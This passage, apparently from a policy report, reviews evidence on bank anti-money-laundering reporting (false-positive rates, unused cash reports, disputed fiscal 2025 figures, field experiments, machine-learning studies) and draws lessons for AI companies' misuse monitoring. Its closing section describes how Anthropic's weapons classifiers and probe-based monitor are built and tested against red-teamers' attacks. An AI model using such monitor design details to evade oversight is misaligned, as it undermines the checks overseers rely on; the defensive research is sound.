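The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on AML compliance and spent about $2.4 billion, which also paid for identity checks and CTRs. FinCEN estimated in 2024 that completing one SAR takes 1.98 hours, while a Bank Policy Institute survey that year found an average of 21.41 hours, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Most of the gap seems to come from which tasks each estimate includes. Industry groups argued that an estimate should cover reviewing the alert, gathering documents, filling in the form and getting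 approval.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

People who work on AML often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a Columbia University white paper, gives this range as the industry average. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, collected the published estimates and interviewed 63 specialists. The estimates range from about 70% to 95% and were published between 2010 and 2020 by four consultancies (EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey). The interviewees most often quoted 80 to 90%.

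In these estimates, an alert is a "false positive" if the bank's own investigators decide that the activity was neither unusual nor suspicious. The investigators don't learn whether they were right, so the bank records a false positive even when they wrongly dismiss a launderer's deposits, and a success even when they report an honest restaurant owner.

The industry's figure also differs from the false-positive rate as defined earlier, which is the share of innocent customers or transactions that the monitoring flags. It is closer to 100% minus precision, but based on analysts' opinions of which alerts are correct. The two measures can differ greatly. Redhead estimates that fewer than 1 in 20,000 monitored transactions lead to a report. If exactly 1 in 20,000 did, and 5% of alerts led to a report, about 1 in 1,000 transactions would raise an alert. The bank's software would then flag only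 0.1% of transactions, but its staff would still dismiss 95% of the alerts. AI companies could create the same confusion if they published the share of flags that their reviewers dismiss and called it a false-positive rate.

The share of alerts that led to a report varied widely by type of banking. According to EY figures reported by Redhead, it was 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. Interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of alerts raised by employees led to a report, and several police officers and regulators found these reports more useful because they contained more detail. A teller who has talked to the customer can rule out many innocent explanations before raising an alert. But tellers see only a small part of what passes through a bank, so we can infer little from this higher rate about how many launderers they miss.

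Redhead blames some of the wasted alerts on banks that install monitoring software and never adjust its settings. The larger problem is that a bank sees only its own part of a laundering scheme and doesn't really know what laundering looks like in payment data. One investigator told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card". A bank learns that its software missed a fraud when the victim calls, but usually nobody calls to report laundering.

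Banks have tried machine learning, and vendors and compliance staff told Redhead in 2020 that ranking alerts by their similarity to past ones could cut false positives by 40 to 50%. But if a bank dismisses 95 of every 100 alerts and reports five, even halving the false alerts would leave 47 or 48 of them for the same five reports, so about 90% of alerts would still be false. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, and newer systems may do better. The reduction also depends on analysts' past decisions being right, because software trained on those decisions will repeat their mistakes.

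A bank can't simply set its software to raise fewer alerts. FinCEN has penalised banks for capping alerts at the number their staff could handle, because the caps made the banks miss activity they should have reported. Regulators have not punished banks in the same way for reviewing too many alerts.

### Cash reports that nobody opens

CTRs make up most of the reports in FinCEN's database, and banks file them without needing to suspect anyone. GAO found that, of the roughly 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's online portal during that period.

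The portal's records miss searches that agencies run in their own systems. In fiscal 2025 the portal accounted for only 2.5 million of the 63.9 million searches that FinCEN counted. GAO therefore also obtained access records from five agencies' internal systems. It found that in 2023 agencies opened less than 3% of the CTRs filed over the previous ten years, whether through the portal or through these systems. This figure covers one year of use, so it can't be added to the 5.4% or compared directly with it. Both figures suggest that police have not opened the great majority of CTRs, although they may still open some of them.

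Inflation explains part of the excess. If the Treasury had raised the $10,000 threshold with prices since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. It recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by adjusting the threshold, and FinCEN agreed.

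Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, defend the current threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs). According to the IRS (2026), 66.8% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect who appeared in a CTR. Nearly half had a suspect with a CTR for less than $20,000, and the median amounts were slightly above $12,000. A threshold of $72,880 would have removed many of these reports.

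It is less clear whether the investigators would have missed them. Tax investigators look into many businesses that handle cash, and honest ones generate CTRs too. To judge how informative a CTR is, we would need the likelihood ratio from the previous section, which requires comparing suspects with similar taxpayers who are not suspects, but the IRS published the figure only for suspects.

FinCEN has lowered the threshold in parts of the southwest border area, where money transmitters and similar businesses must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). When FinCEN renewed this order in September 2026, it dropped counties in California and Arizona and limited the order in Texas and New Mexico to particular zip codes. If laundering is concentrated in those places, a low threshold there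 will produce a higher share of useful reports than the same threshold would nationwide. It also puts more of the monitoring burden on the people who live there.

### What investigators use

Police generally value the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. More than 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. Users most often found them helpful for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing investigation. In 2018, agencies searched FinCEN's database as part of about 133,000 cases, 31% more than in 2014.

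GAO's survey is sound evidence that investigators use the database, but it measures the share of investigators who find something, not the share of reports that help. A detective who searches for ten suspects and finds one revealing SAR will reasonably answer that SARs are useful, even if millions of others are worthless.

FinCEN's own survey is weaker evidence. About 1,400 users of its search tool responded in fiscal 2025, of whom 91% found the data valuable and 86% had used it to open an investigation or a regulatory examination. FinCEN warns that fewer than 80% of the users it approached replied and that it did not check how respondents differed from nonrespondents. People who rarely find anything useful in the database may have been less likely to answer.

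Estimates of the share of reports that police use soon after they arrive are much lower. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10% of reports received by the EU's financial intelligence units were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, put the figure at 1 to 2%.

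Based on figures in FinCEN's review, subjects of FBI investigations in five programs, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and organised crime, appeared in 20,132 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025. That is about 0.4% of the 4.8 million SARs filed that year, though some may have been counted under more than one program.

| Measure | Share of reports | What it leaves out |
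|---|---|---|
| Inquiry to the bank, US, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | 4% at the median bank | Police who read the SAR without contacting the bank |
| Immediate investigative value, EU, 2017 (Europol, cited by Redhead) | about 10% | Use in later cases |
| Immediate use, officials' estimates, 2019 (cited by Redhead) | 1 to 2% | Use in later cases; any actual count |
| Subject of an FBI investigation in five programs, fiscal 2025 (FinCEN) | about 0.4% | All other agencies and FBI programs |

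These figures measure different things, so the spread from 0.4% to 10% doesn't show that American reports are worse than European ones. But they all show that only a small minority of reports lead to prompt action. That could be because banks report defensively, as the "crying wolf" model predicts, or because the police have too few investigators. Redhead also notes that some good reports go unused because they don't fit an agency's current priorities.

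### The dispute over fiscal 2025

Supporters and critics of the bank reporting system drew opposite conclusions from the same cases when FinCEN published its review in May 2026. Tax investigators had searched bank reports in 94% of their cases. Almost 89% of the investigations they opened had at least one bank report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% had begun with one.

Guy Ficco, who heads the tax investigators, said that bank data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". Anthony (2026) concludes that the system has failed in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Anthony compares the total number of reports filed in the year with an estimate of how many investigations began with a report.

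Of the 28.7 million reports, only 4.8 million are suspicious activity reports (SARs). Another 21.5 million are currency transaction reports (CTRs), and about 1.8 million are reports of foreign accounts. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) gives 2.3 million SARs for 2019, so by these official counts the number of SARs roughly doubled in six years.

Anthony's figure of 275 investigations is too low. He estimated the 2025 total at 2,631 from earlier years, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it was 2,792. Bank reports started 11.7% of investigations, which is about 327, or about 308 using his estimate. He seems to have reached 275 by counting only the investigations that began with a SAR, which made up 89.3% of those that began with any bank report. He also writes that CTRs started 9.2% of investigations, but in FinCEN's review the 9.2% is a share of the 11.7%, so CTRs started only about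 1% of all investigations, or about 30.

The corrections hardly weaken his argument. Banks and other firms filed about 16,000 SARs for each tax investigation that began with a SAR, and about 700,000 CTRs for each one that began with a CTR. The larger problem is that these figures cover only the tax investigators. FinCEN gave no comparable figure for the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration or state and local police, so nobody can calculate the total number of investigations that began with a bank report.

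FinCEN counted 5,957 people whom the FBI arrested in fiscal 2025 and who were "tied to" bank reports. Anthony divides this by 28.7 million reports and gets a success rate of 0.02%, even if a report prompted every arrest. But arrests per report can't measure precision, because one case can involve hundreds of reports. In the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case, though these cases were probably larger than most.

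The tax investigators' 89% has problems too. It resembles recall because it is the share of known cases that had a report, but true recall would also include tax criminals whom nobody has investigated, and they may be less likely to appear in bank reports. The 89% also counts any report about the suspect, even one that added nothing. Some banks may have filed reports because an investigator had already asked them about the customer. The figure also varies by type of crime, from 99% of refund fraud cases in fiscal 2023 to 2025 to 63% of cases about unpaid employment taxes.

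The investigators also point to a 98% conviction rate in cases with bank reports, compared with the 90% that the IRS gave for all its criminal cases in fiscal 2024. The two rates probably cover different sets of cases, so the comparison can't show that bank reports help to win convictions. If both were calculated in the same way and about 89% of cases had a report, the conviction rate in the remaining cases would have to be about 28%, which is hard to believe.

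The figures show that the database is mainly useful for looking up people whom investigators already suspect. Anthony argues that the police could get the same records on these suspects with a warrant. FinCEN already runs a narrower search of this kind. In fiscal 2025 agencies asked banks, through FinCEN, about 6,883 people and organisations suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and received 64,259 positive responses. Such a search tells investigators where a suspect has accounts without requiring banks to report anyone in advance. But it does not provide the bank's explanation of why the activity looked wrong, which a SAR includes. It also requires the police to have a suspect already, so it would not have started any of the 327 investigations that began with a report.

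An AI company that keeps its users' conversations can hand them over when the police already have a suspect and the right legal papers, without having reported thousands of other users beforehand. Referring a user to the police helps mainly when they would not otherwise have known about that user, so the 11.7% is a better guide to the possible value of referrals than the 89%.

The cost of bank reporting is also in dispute. Anthony cites an estimate of $59 billion a year for the financial industry from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. In its 2020 review, GAO examined 11 banks and credit unions in detail, too few to estimate a national total. Their direct costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million, or about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest.

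### Why banks rarely learn whether a report helped

Better records could settle much of this dispute, but GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used bank reports or whether the reports affected the outcome of a case. FinCEN therefore could not give banks full feedback on which reports were useful.

A January 2021 law required the Department of Justice to produce yearly statistics, including how often bank reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics. They said their computer systems made it hard to connect a report with what happened later in a case. Two agencies did track some uses of the reports, but the department left their data out of its first yearly report because it had no procedure for following up on its requests. The FBI arrest figures in FinCEN's latest review are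 an improvement, but an arrest can be "tied to" a bank report without having resulted from it.

Without feedback, banks judge their software by their own past decisions. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, criticises banks for making sure that no past SAR is "left behind" when they change their monitoring. Suppose a bank reported 100 restaurants last year, 90 of them defensively. If it requires its new software to flag all 100 again, the software will also flag the 90 that the bank reported defensively. The group recommends giving up some past cases to find more valuable ones. To do that well, a bank has to know which of its past reports the police found valuable.

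The Wolfsberg Group represents banks that want a lighter burden, and it doesn't count useful reports either, but its point about the software doesn't depend on such a count. An AI company that trains a misuse classifier on its reviewers' past decisions faces the same problem. If reviewers routinely flag crime novelists, the classifier will learn to flag them too, and it will score as highly accurate when tested against the reviewers' decisions.

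Some feedback has begun to reach banks. In March 2025 the tax investigators started a program to tell financial firms how useful their reports are. They also lead or take part in teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to read reports and assign leads. These teams seized $385.4 million in assets between fiscal 2023 and 2025. But with 4.8 million SARs filed a year, nobody could send a considered reply to each. AI companies make far fewer referrals. OpenAI makes about 200 a quarter, few enough that police could plausibly tell the company what they found in every case, if the law allowed it and someone asked them to.

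### Judging programs by effectiveness

Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, regulators would judge AML programs by their effectiveness rather than their technical compliance. Banks would have more freedom to move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. If a bank had set up its program properly, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. Three other banking regulators issued matching proposals at the same time. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in July, which would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. The rules were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

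This was FinCEN's third attempt. In September 2020 it asked for comments on how to define an effective program, and its suggested definition included providing highly useful information to the authorities. It received 111 comments. FinCEN notes that many banks and other commenters worried about added work and about examiners' unclear or inconsistent expectations. It made a fuller proposal in July 2024, after Congress had passed the 2020 act.

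If Takáts's model is right, the new approach should reduce defensive reporting. In the earlier example, the bank reported everything once the fine for a missed case exceeded $10 million. Suppose the fine is $20 million, but under the new rules only one proven miss in four leads to a fine. The average penalty per proven miss would fall to $5 million, and the bank would stop reporting its low-signal transactions but still report the suspicious ones.

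Banks may not trust regulators to be so lenient. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. GAO found that from fiscal 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year for some violation of the reporting law, though few of these violations involved weaknesses in a bank's whole program. A compliance officer who has been through these examinations may keep filing weak reports until examiners have clearly changed their behaviour.

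It is harder to tell whether a program is effective. FinCEN wants banks to give police the most useful information about the most serious threats, but banks seldom find out which information was useful. Examiners who can't see results will have to look at the program's design, risk assessment and staff assignments, which could lead back to the box-ticking that FinCEN wants to end. Canada or any other country that writes rules for AI companies would have the same problem if it required "effective" monitoring without requiring the police to record what came of referrals.

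The FATF (2026) and two regional bodies assessed the United States after a visit in March. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported in December that they found the country's controls against money laundering and terrorist financing weak. A country can have too many reports and still lack important information. In August 2026, for example, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to it, so a detective who finds a SAR about an American shell company can't count on a federal register to show who owns it.

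## Experiments and statistical studies of bank monitoring

Official statistics show how many reports banks file, but not which customers were guilty or how banks would have behaved under different pressure. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by posing as risky customers, studying banks before and after inspections, comparing reports with convictions, and testing detection software on old or invented payments.

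### Posing as a risky customer

Many launderers hide behind shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. Anonymous shell companies are especially useful to them because nobody can trace the real owners. International rules therefore require the firms that set up and sell companies to find out who is buying. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman describes how Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested how many firms complied, and whether a customer's riskiness or information about the law made a difference. The researchers invented 21 consultants with different risk profiles and sent more than 7,400 emails in the consultants' names to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

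In 48% of the replies, the firm failed to follow the international rules on identifying customers, which require firms to ask for notarised identity documents and check high-risk customers more closely. Even obviously risky customers could obtain anonymous companies. About half of the emails got no reply, so roughly a quarter of all emails led to such a failure. Of the firms that didn't reply, some may have been suspicious and others just busy.

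Some of the failures may have happened because firms didn't know the international rules. In a later survey, only 30% of such firms had received a briefing on them, and the rest knew only their national laws.

A shell company is of little use to a launderer without a bank account, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) turned to banks in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*. They legally set up real companies in several countries, and research assistants emailed banks to ask for accounts on the companies' behalf. They started from a list of 34,000 banks in the SWIFT payment-messaging network and found email addresses for more than 5,000 head offices and branches. They planned to approach each one three times, three months apart so that nobody would notice the study.

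The researchers chose at random which email each bank received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails rather than to differences between the banks. About half the emails came from companies in smaller rich countries with little corruption. Others came from companies in the United States, Britain, tax havens, or countries known for corruption or terrorist financing. The sender mentioned recent business of more than $250,000, $2.5 million or $25 million. Some emails also reminded the bank of the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or said that the owner would not disclose his identity.

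*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks "only marginally differentiated", if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies in how often they engaged with the emailed request, offered their services and properly identified the owners. Banks didn't respond to the amount of money either, so greed doesn't explain the result. An earlier summary, *Banking Bad* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), had called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk" and noted that scholars the researchers surveyed had expected otherwise. The researchers suggest that bank staff follow routines and send much the same answer to everyone.

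Most banks probably never answered the experiment's emails. Before the experiment, the researchers sent every bank a harmless question about international transactions, and 70% of branches did not reply. The researchers then tried to phone 95 of those branches, and more than three-quarters were unreachable. The results therefore mainly describe the minority of banks that answer emails from strangers. A friendly answer also doesn't mean the bank would open an account, since it might send a standard reply and check the company properly later.

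British regulators found a similar problem in a 2011 survey that Findley and colleagues cite. A third of the banks surveyed did not establish who really owned a corporate account, even when the risk of laundering was very high.

It is less clear how much laundering the banks would have prevented by passing the test. All the companies in the experiment were honest, and many differed only in where they were registered. If a company from a corrupt country is only slightly more likely than others to launder money, ignoring the country will cause a bank to miss few launderers. A bank that turned away every such company would reject many honest ones. International rules tell banks to consider the country, so the experiment is good evidence that banks don't follow the rules, but weaker evidence about how well they detect crime. Banks have much more reason for concern when a customer insists on hiding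 the owner's identity.

### What banks do after an inspection

Banks have to monitor accounts after customers open them. Gara and colleagues used quarterly data on 736 Italian banks from 2012 and 2013 to study whether supervisors can make banks do this better. Supervisors inspected 325 of the banks in that period. After 192 of the inspections, they took disciplinary action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine.

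Inspected banks filed about 3.6 more reports in the quarter after the visit than in the quarter before it, after subtracting the change over the same period at similar banks that had no visit. That increase is 18% of the average for all banks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects all banks alike. The raw averages for inspected banks, 22 reports a quarter before the visit and 40 after it, overstate the effect because the "after" figures include more data from large banks, which file more reports anyway. Inspected banks also became about eight percentage points more likely to file at least one report in a quarter, and large banks reacted more strongly than small ones.

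Under the "crying wolf" model, pressure on banks may produce mostly weak reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk in each report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. After an inspection, reports rated 0 to 2 rose by about 1.6 a quarter and those rated 3 to 5 by about 1.7. If a bank had been filing 100 reports, half of them rated 3 to 5, it would now file 118, with about 59 rated 3 to 5. The share of high-rated reports would be the same, but the unit would have about nine more high-rated reports and nine more low-rated ones to read.

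After inspections, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk. They may have become better at finding laundering, or they may have wanted to look better to the inspectors. The unit's own ratings showed no clear rise in the share of high-risk reports, which gives little support to the first explanation.

The increase came mainly from banks that supervisors disciplined. Inspections without consequences had no clear effect on the number of reports. This makes sense, because a bank that passes an inspection learns that its current procedures are good enough.

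The study's main weakness is that supervisors didn't choose banks at random. If they tended to visit banks that were about to expand their monitoring anyway, the study would overestimate the effect of the visits. Inspected and uninspected banks followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes this less likely. The risk rating is only an early judgment, and nobody checked whether the customers rated high-risk were launderers. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two authorities that carried out the inspections.

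The result is compatible with Takáts's model, which predicts that moderate penalties improve reporting and only excessive ones ruin it. Most of the pressure in the Italian study was probably moderate.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion by studying a 2009 reform in Italy, which replaced standard criteria for suspicion with banks' own judgment of the risk. The reform was meant to reduce useless reports. The researchers asked whether banks had instead begun to report customers on weaker evidence.

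Nobody can observe how much evidence a bank requires before it files a report, so the study estimated it from the number of reports in each province relative to crimes that produce money to launder, such as drug trafficking and fraud. A rise in reports per crime suggested that banks were asking for less evidence. By this measure, banks lowered their threshold between 2009 and 2012. The intelligence unit also dismissed a larger share of reports in 2009 and 2010 than in 2008, which suggests more false alarms.

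This evidence has serious weaknesses. The researchers estimated the threshold from the number of reports and then showed that a lower threshold went with more reports, so some of that relationship is built into the calculation. Their figures on false alarms also depend on how quickly the intelligence unit worked. One of them counts reports that the unit received but did not analyse, and the unit had a growing backlog at the time. When the figures later improved, the researchers credited the unit's new computer system. They had no data on missed cases, so they inferred from their theoretical model that banks were missing fewer launderers.

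Both studies could be right. Banks may have filed many weak reports while they were learning the new system, and an inspection a few years later may have pushed an individual bank to monitor more carefully. Gara and colleagues have the better evidence on whether pressure only produces weak reports, because they compared banks over the same months and had a rating for each report.

### Whether more reports lead to more convictions

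A highly rated report does little good if it leads to no result. In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2026) compared reports with later convictions in the European Union. They used report counts from 2006 to 2014 for all 28 countries then in the EU, and conviction figures up to 2016. Reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country over the eight years, but convictions remained rare, averaging about one a year per 100,000 people.

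Countries with more reports per person also have more convictions. This could mean that reporting helps, or that rich countries with well-funded prosecutors have more of both. To remove constant differences between countries, the researchers compared each country with its own past. They then removed the general upward trend in convictions across Europe.

The table shows what their estimates imply for a country that doubles its reports. It uses average convictions over the next three years and the simplest version of each analysis.

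| Comparison | Change in convictions when reports double | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All countries and years together | +39% | +19% to +64% |
| Each country with its own past | +69% | +19% to +141% |
| Each country with its own past, without the general trend | +13% | −9% to +41% |

The trend makes so much difference because convictions were rising by about 23% a year regardless of the number of reports. Jensen and colleagues suspect that political pressure from governments to act against laundering led banks to file more reports and prosecutors to take on more cases. If so, the reports need not have caused the increase in prosecutions.

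The researchers conclude that a country can't count on more reports to produce more convictions. This is a fair reading, but the last row of the table doesn't show that extra reports are useless, because its range includes both a small fall in convictions and a rise as large as the one in the first row. Conviction figures are missing for five countries and for many years in others, so the data are too incomplete to distinguish no effect from a moderately useful one.

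Even the more favourable estimates suggest that doubling the number of reports less than doubles the number of convictions. A government should discourage the extra reports if they are weak, as Takáts predicts, but hire more prosecutors if the existing ones already have as many cases as they can handle.

Convictions are also an incomplete measure of success. The study counts the conviction of a minor courier the same as that of a cartel's banker, and it leaves out tax evasion convictions that a report helped to secure. The researchers also checked convictions for corruption, drug trafficking and fraud, and found no clear and consistent link with reports there either. Countries also define a report differently. The Netherlands, for instance, counts transactions that are merely unusual.

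Jensen and colleagues doubt that heavy reporting deters launderers if it doesn't lead to convictions, because banks keep reports secret. A launderer who never hears about a report has nothing to fear from it unless it leads to a frozen account, an investigation or a trial.

How a country uses its bank reports may matter more than how many it has. Jensen and colleagues cite a comparison of the United States and the Netherlands after both had told banks to focus on risk. American banks filed more reports while laundering convictions fell, and the opposite happened in the Netherlands. The comparison attributed the Dutch result to a more cooperative relationship between regulators and banks. Two countries are too few to prove this, but the Dutch case shows that convictions can rise while reports fall.

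Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or forfeit between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. Banks may have reported some of the remaining money without the police being able to seize it, so these percentages don't measure how much banks missed. They are also uncertain because the total amount of illicit money is a rough guess.

### How a lax bank can file more reports

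*Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, argues that a bank that files many reports may be attracting criminals, although regulators may see the reports as a sign of vigilance. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between strict and lax reporting. Strict reporting reduces the risk of a fine, but lax reporting brings in customers who have something to hide. Criminals can learn which banks are lax from each other or by noticing how many questions the staff ask.

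Suppose a strict bank has 100 launderers as customers and reports 90 of them. A lax bank reports only 60% of its launderers, but its reputation for laxity has attracted 200, so it files 120 reports. It misses 80 launderers, while the strict bank misses 10. Yet the lax bank would look more vigilant to anyone who only counted reports.

The model predicts that a bank under pressure to make profits is more likely to choose lax reporting, because it needs the extra business and has less to lose from a fine. Whether it then files more or fewer reports depends on how many criminals it attracts. The researchers tested this using county counts of American SARs on money laundering from the mid-2010s onwards. They compared changes in each county with changes in other counties in the same state and year.

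Counties whose banks were less profitable had slightly more SARs. Counties where banks' return on assets was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, had about 1.7% fewer reports. A similar increase in banks' capital relative to their assets was associated with about 4% fewer. Competition between banks seemed to matter more, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much.

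Poor counties might have both struggling banks and more crime, so the researchers looked for something that changed bank profits without changing local crime. Shale gas drilling brought unexpected money to some banks, which then had more to spend at their branches, including those elsewhere. As drilling expanded, SARs fell in counties where these banks had branches. The researchers also controlled for SARs from casinos and money transmitters, a rough measure of local crime, and the link between bank profits and bank SARs remained.

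Defensive reporting is another possible explanation, since a struggling bank might fear a fine more than a rich one does. Gao and colleagues argue against it because banks that filed more SARs were more likely to receive a money laundering penalty later. If the reports had been mere precautions, they say, the number of reports shouldn't have predicted violations. This argument isn't decisive, because regulators often take years to impose a penalty, and a bank that knows it is under investigation may file more reports in the meantime.

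The study's main weakness is that nobody observed the criminals choosing a bank. The researchers inferred their movements by combining counts of reports and penalties with assumptions about how criminals and banks behave. The shale evidence makes it fairly credible that profits affect reporting, but the explanation that lax banks attract criminals is less certain.

This is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to rank firms by how many customers they report. An AI company that closes more accounts than its rivals may have better detection, or its weak safeguards may have attracted more people who want to misuse its models.

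### Training software on past reports

Machine learning might find laundering that fixed rules miss. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning*, tested a machine learning model on real data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The model used information about the customer and earlier payments to estimate the probability that the bank should report a transaction. Analysts could then investigate the transactions with the highest probabilities first.

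The bank's records contained three groups of transactions: those it had reported, those its analysts had investigated and dismissed, and ordinary ones that nobody had investigated. The researchers found that the model performed worse when it was trained only on reported and ordinary transactions, without the dismissed alerts. A restaurant's large cash deposits look very different from a salary payment whether or not the restaurant is laundering money. To learn which restaurants to report, the model needs examples of restaurants that analysts investigated and cleared. The researchers also found that leaving out the ordinary transactions could harm performance.

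The study's model was better than the bank's existing approach at picking out transactions for investigation, judged by how closely each matched the bank's own past decisions. The comparison relied on those decisions because the study had no independent record of which customers were launderers.

Suppose a bank has 200 launderers. Half of them split up cash deposits, and analysts report them all. The other half use false invoices for foreign trade, and analysts have never noticed them. A model that copies the analysts perfectly will find the 100 cash launderers and score 100% on a test against past reports, although its real recall is 50%. A model that found all 200 would appear to have made 100 false accusations, because the bank's records list the invoice launderers as innocent, so developers who trust the test will choose the first model.

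A model that copies analysts' decisions can still be useful. It can save time by ranking alerts as a good analyst would, and fatigue won't affect its rankings at the end of the day. It may also flag a suspicious pattern in an account that nobody had time to examine, if analysts have reported similar accounts before.

A bank can look for launderers its software misses by having analysts investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts. This is expensive when laundering is rare. If one unflagged account in 10,000 belongs to a launderer, analysts would have to investigate 100,000 accounts to find about ten launderers, even if they recognised every one. They also need new evidence, such as invoices or shipping records, or they may miss the same launderers the software did.

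### Searching across several banks

Each bank sees only its own part of a laundering scheme, so the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has tested whether combining several banks' information would help. It used computer-generated accounts and payments, some of which represented laundering.

In Project Aurora, published in 2023, the BIS compared detection within single banks with detection across banks and borders. It also tested ways to analyse the combined data without revealing customers' details to other banks. Software that examined the network of payments across institutions found up to three times as much laundering as the usual rules applied within one bank, with up to 80% fewer false positives.

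These would be large gains for a real bank. Suppose a bank's rules raise 100 alerts, of which five are correct. If both of Aurora's best results applied at once, the bank would have 15 correct alerts and 19 false ones, so almost half of its alerts would be correct, compared with one in 20 before.

Project Hertha (2025), which the BIS ran with the Bank of England, had more modest results. It tested how much the operator of a payment system, who sees payments between all the banks that use it, could add to those banks' monitoring. The test used simulated data with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. With the operator's help, banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone. The improvement was 26% for patterns of crime that were new to the software.

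The two projects tested different changes, so Hertha's smaller gain doesn't contradict Aurora's. Aurora's best results came from replacing simple rules inside single banks with network analysis of the combined data, and both the new method and the combined data could have contributed to the gain. Hertha added a new source of information to monitoring that the banks already had.

Synthetic data solve the DNB study's problem because the developers created the simulated launderers and know exactly how many the software missed. They can also share the data without exposing any real customer, and test several detection methods on the same data.

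But the software can only find the kinds of laundering that the developers thought to include. Innocent customers at real banks lend money to cousins, share accounts after a divorce, and pay builders in instalments when they are short of cash. If the simulated customers lead simpler lives, the software will raise fewer false alarms in the test than in a real bank. Real launderers would also change their methods once they learned how the software worked. The BIS results are therefore good evidence that payments across banks contain useful information, but a bank can't use them to predict its own recall or false-positive rate.

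### Testing with known cases

None of these studies measured how many launderers a real bank's monitoring catches, or how many innocent customers it flags. Together they support the conclusion that supervisors can get banks to file more reports, including more that a financial intelligence unit rates highly, but there is only weak evidence that extra reports lead to more convictions. The number of reports a bank files and its software's success at predicting past reports are both poor guides to how well the bank detects crime.

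A better test would send payments through real banks, with researchers knowing in advance, as in a simulation, which ones should be flagged. Findley and colleagues proposed a step toward this in 2020. They planned to open some of the accounts that banks offered them and wire money between their own companies. With permission from the authorities, researchers could also send payments that imitate known laundering schemes. The share that banks reported would directly estimate recall for those schemes. Comparable payments from unusual but honest businesses would show how often banks flag innocent customers.

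Researchers would need permission to imitate money laundering because some imitations, such as structuring, are crimes even when the money is clean. An AI company faces fewer obstacles. It can create test accounts on its own service, have them send harmful and harmless requests, and count how many of each its monitoring flags.

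## Tests of AI misuse detectors

AI companies already test misuse detectors on requests that experts, investigators or other AI models have judged harmful, and count how many the detectors flag. Most of these tests cover single requests or conversations rather than whole accounts. For some tests, the companies report recall (the share of harmful cases flagged) but not the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged).

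### Anthropic's weapons classifier

Anthropic's best-documented detector screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version, which Anthropic trained on invented examples based on written rules about what to allow. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

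Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a two-stage successor. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the chatbot computes those numbers anyway. It averages its scores over neighbouring words so that a single odd word does not trigger the second stage. If the average is high enough, a separate model scores the question and answer together, and the system blocks the answer if the two detectors' combined score is too high.

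A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues examined this using attacks by red-teamers, people Anthropic asked to break through its defences. The probe's scores matched the separate model's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' scores matched each other. Pairing the probe with the separate model also let fewer attacks through than pairing the two classifiers.

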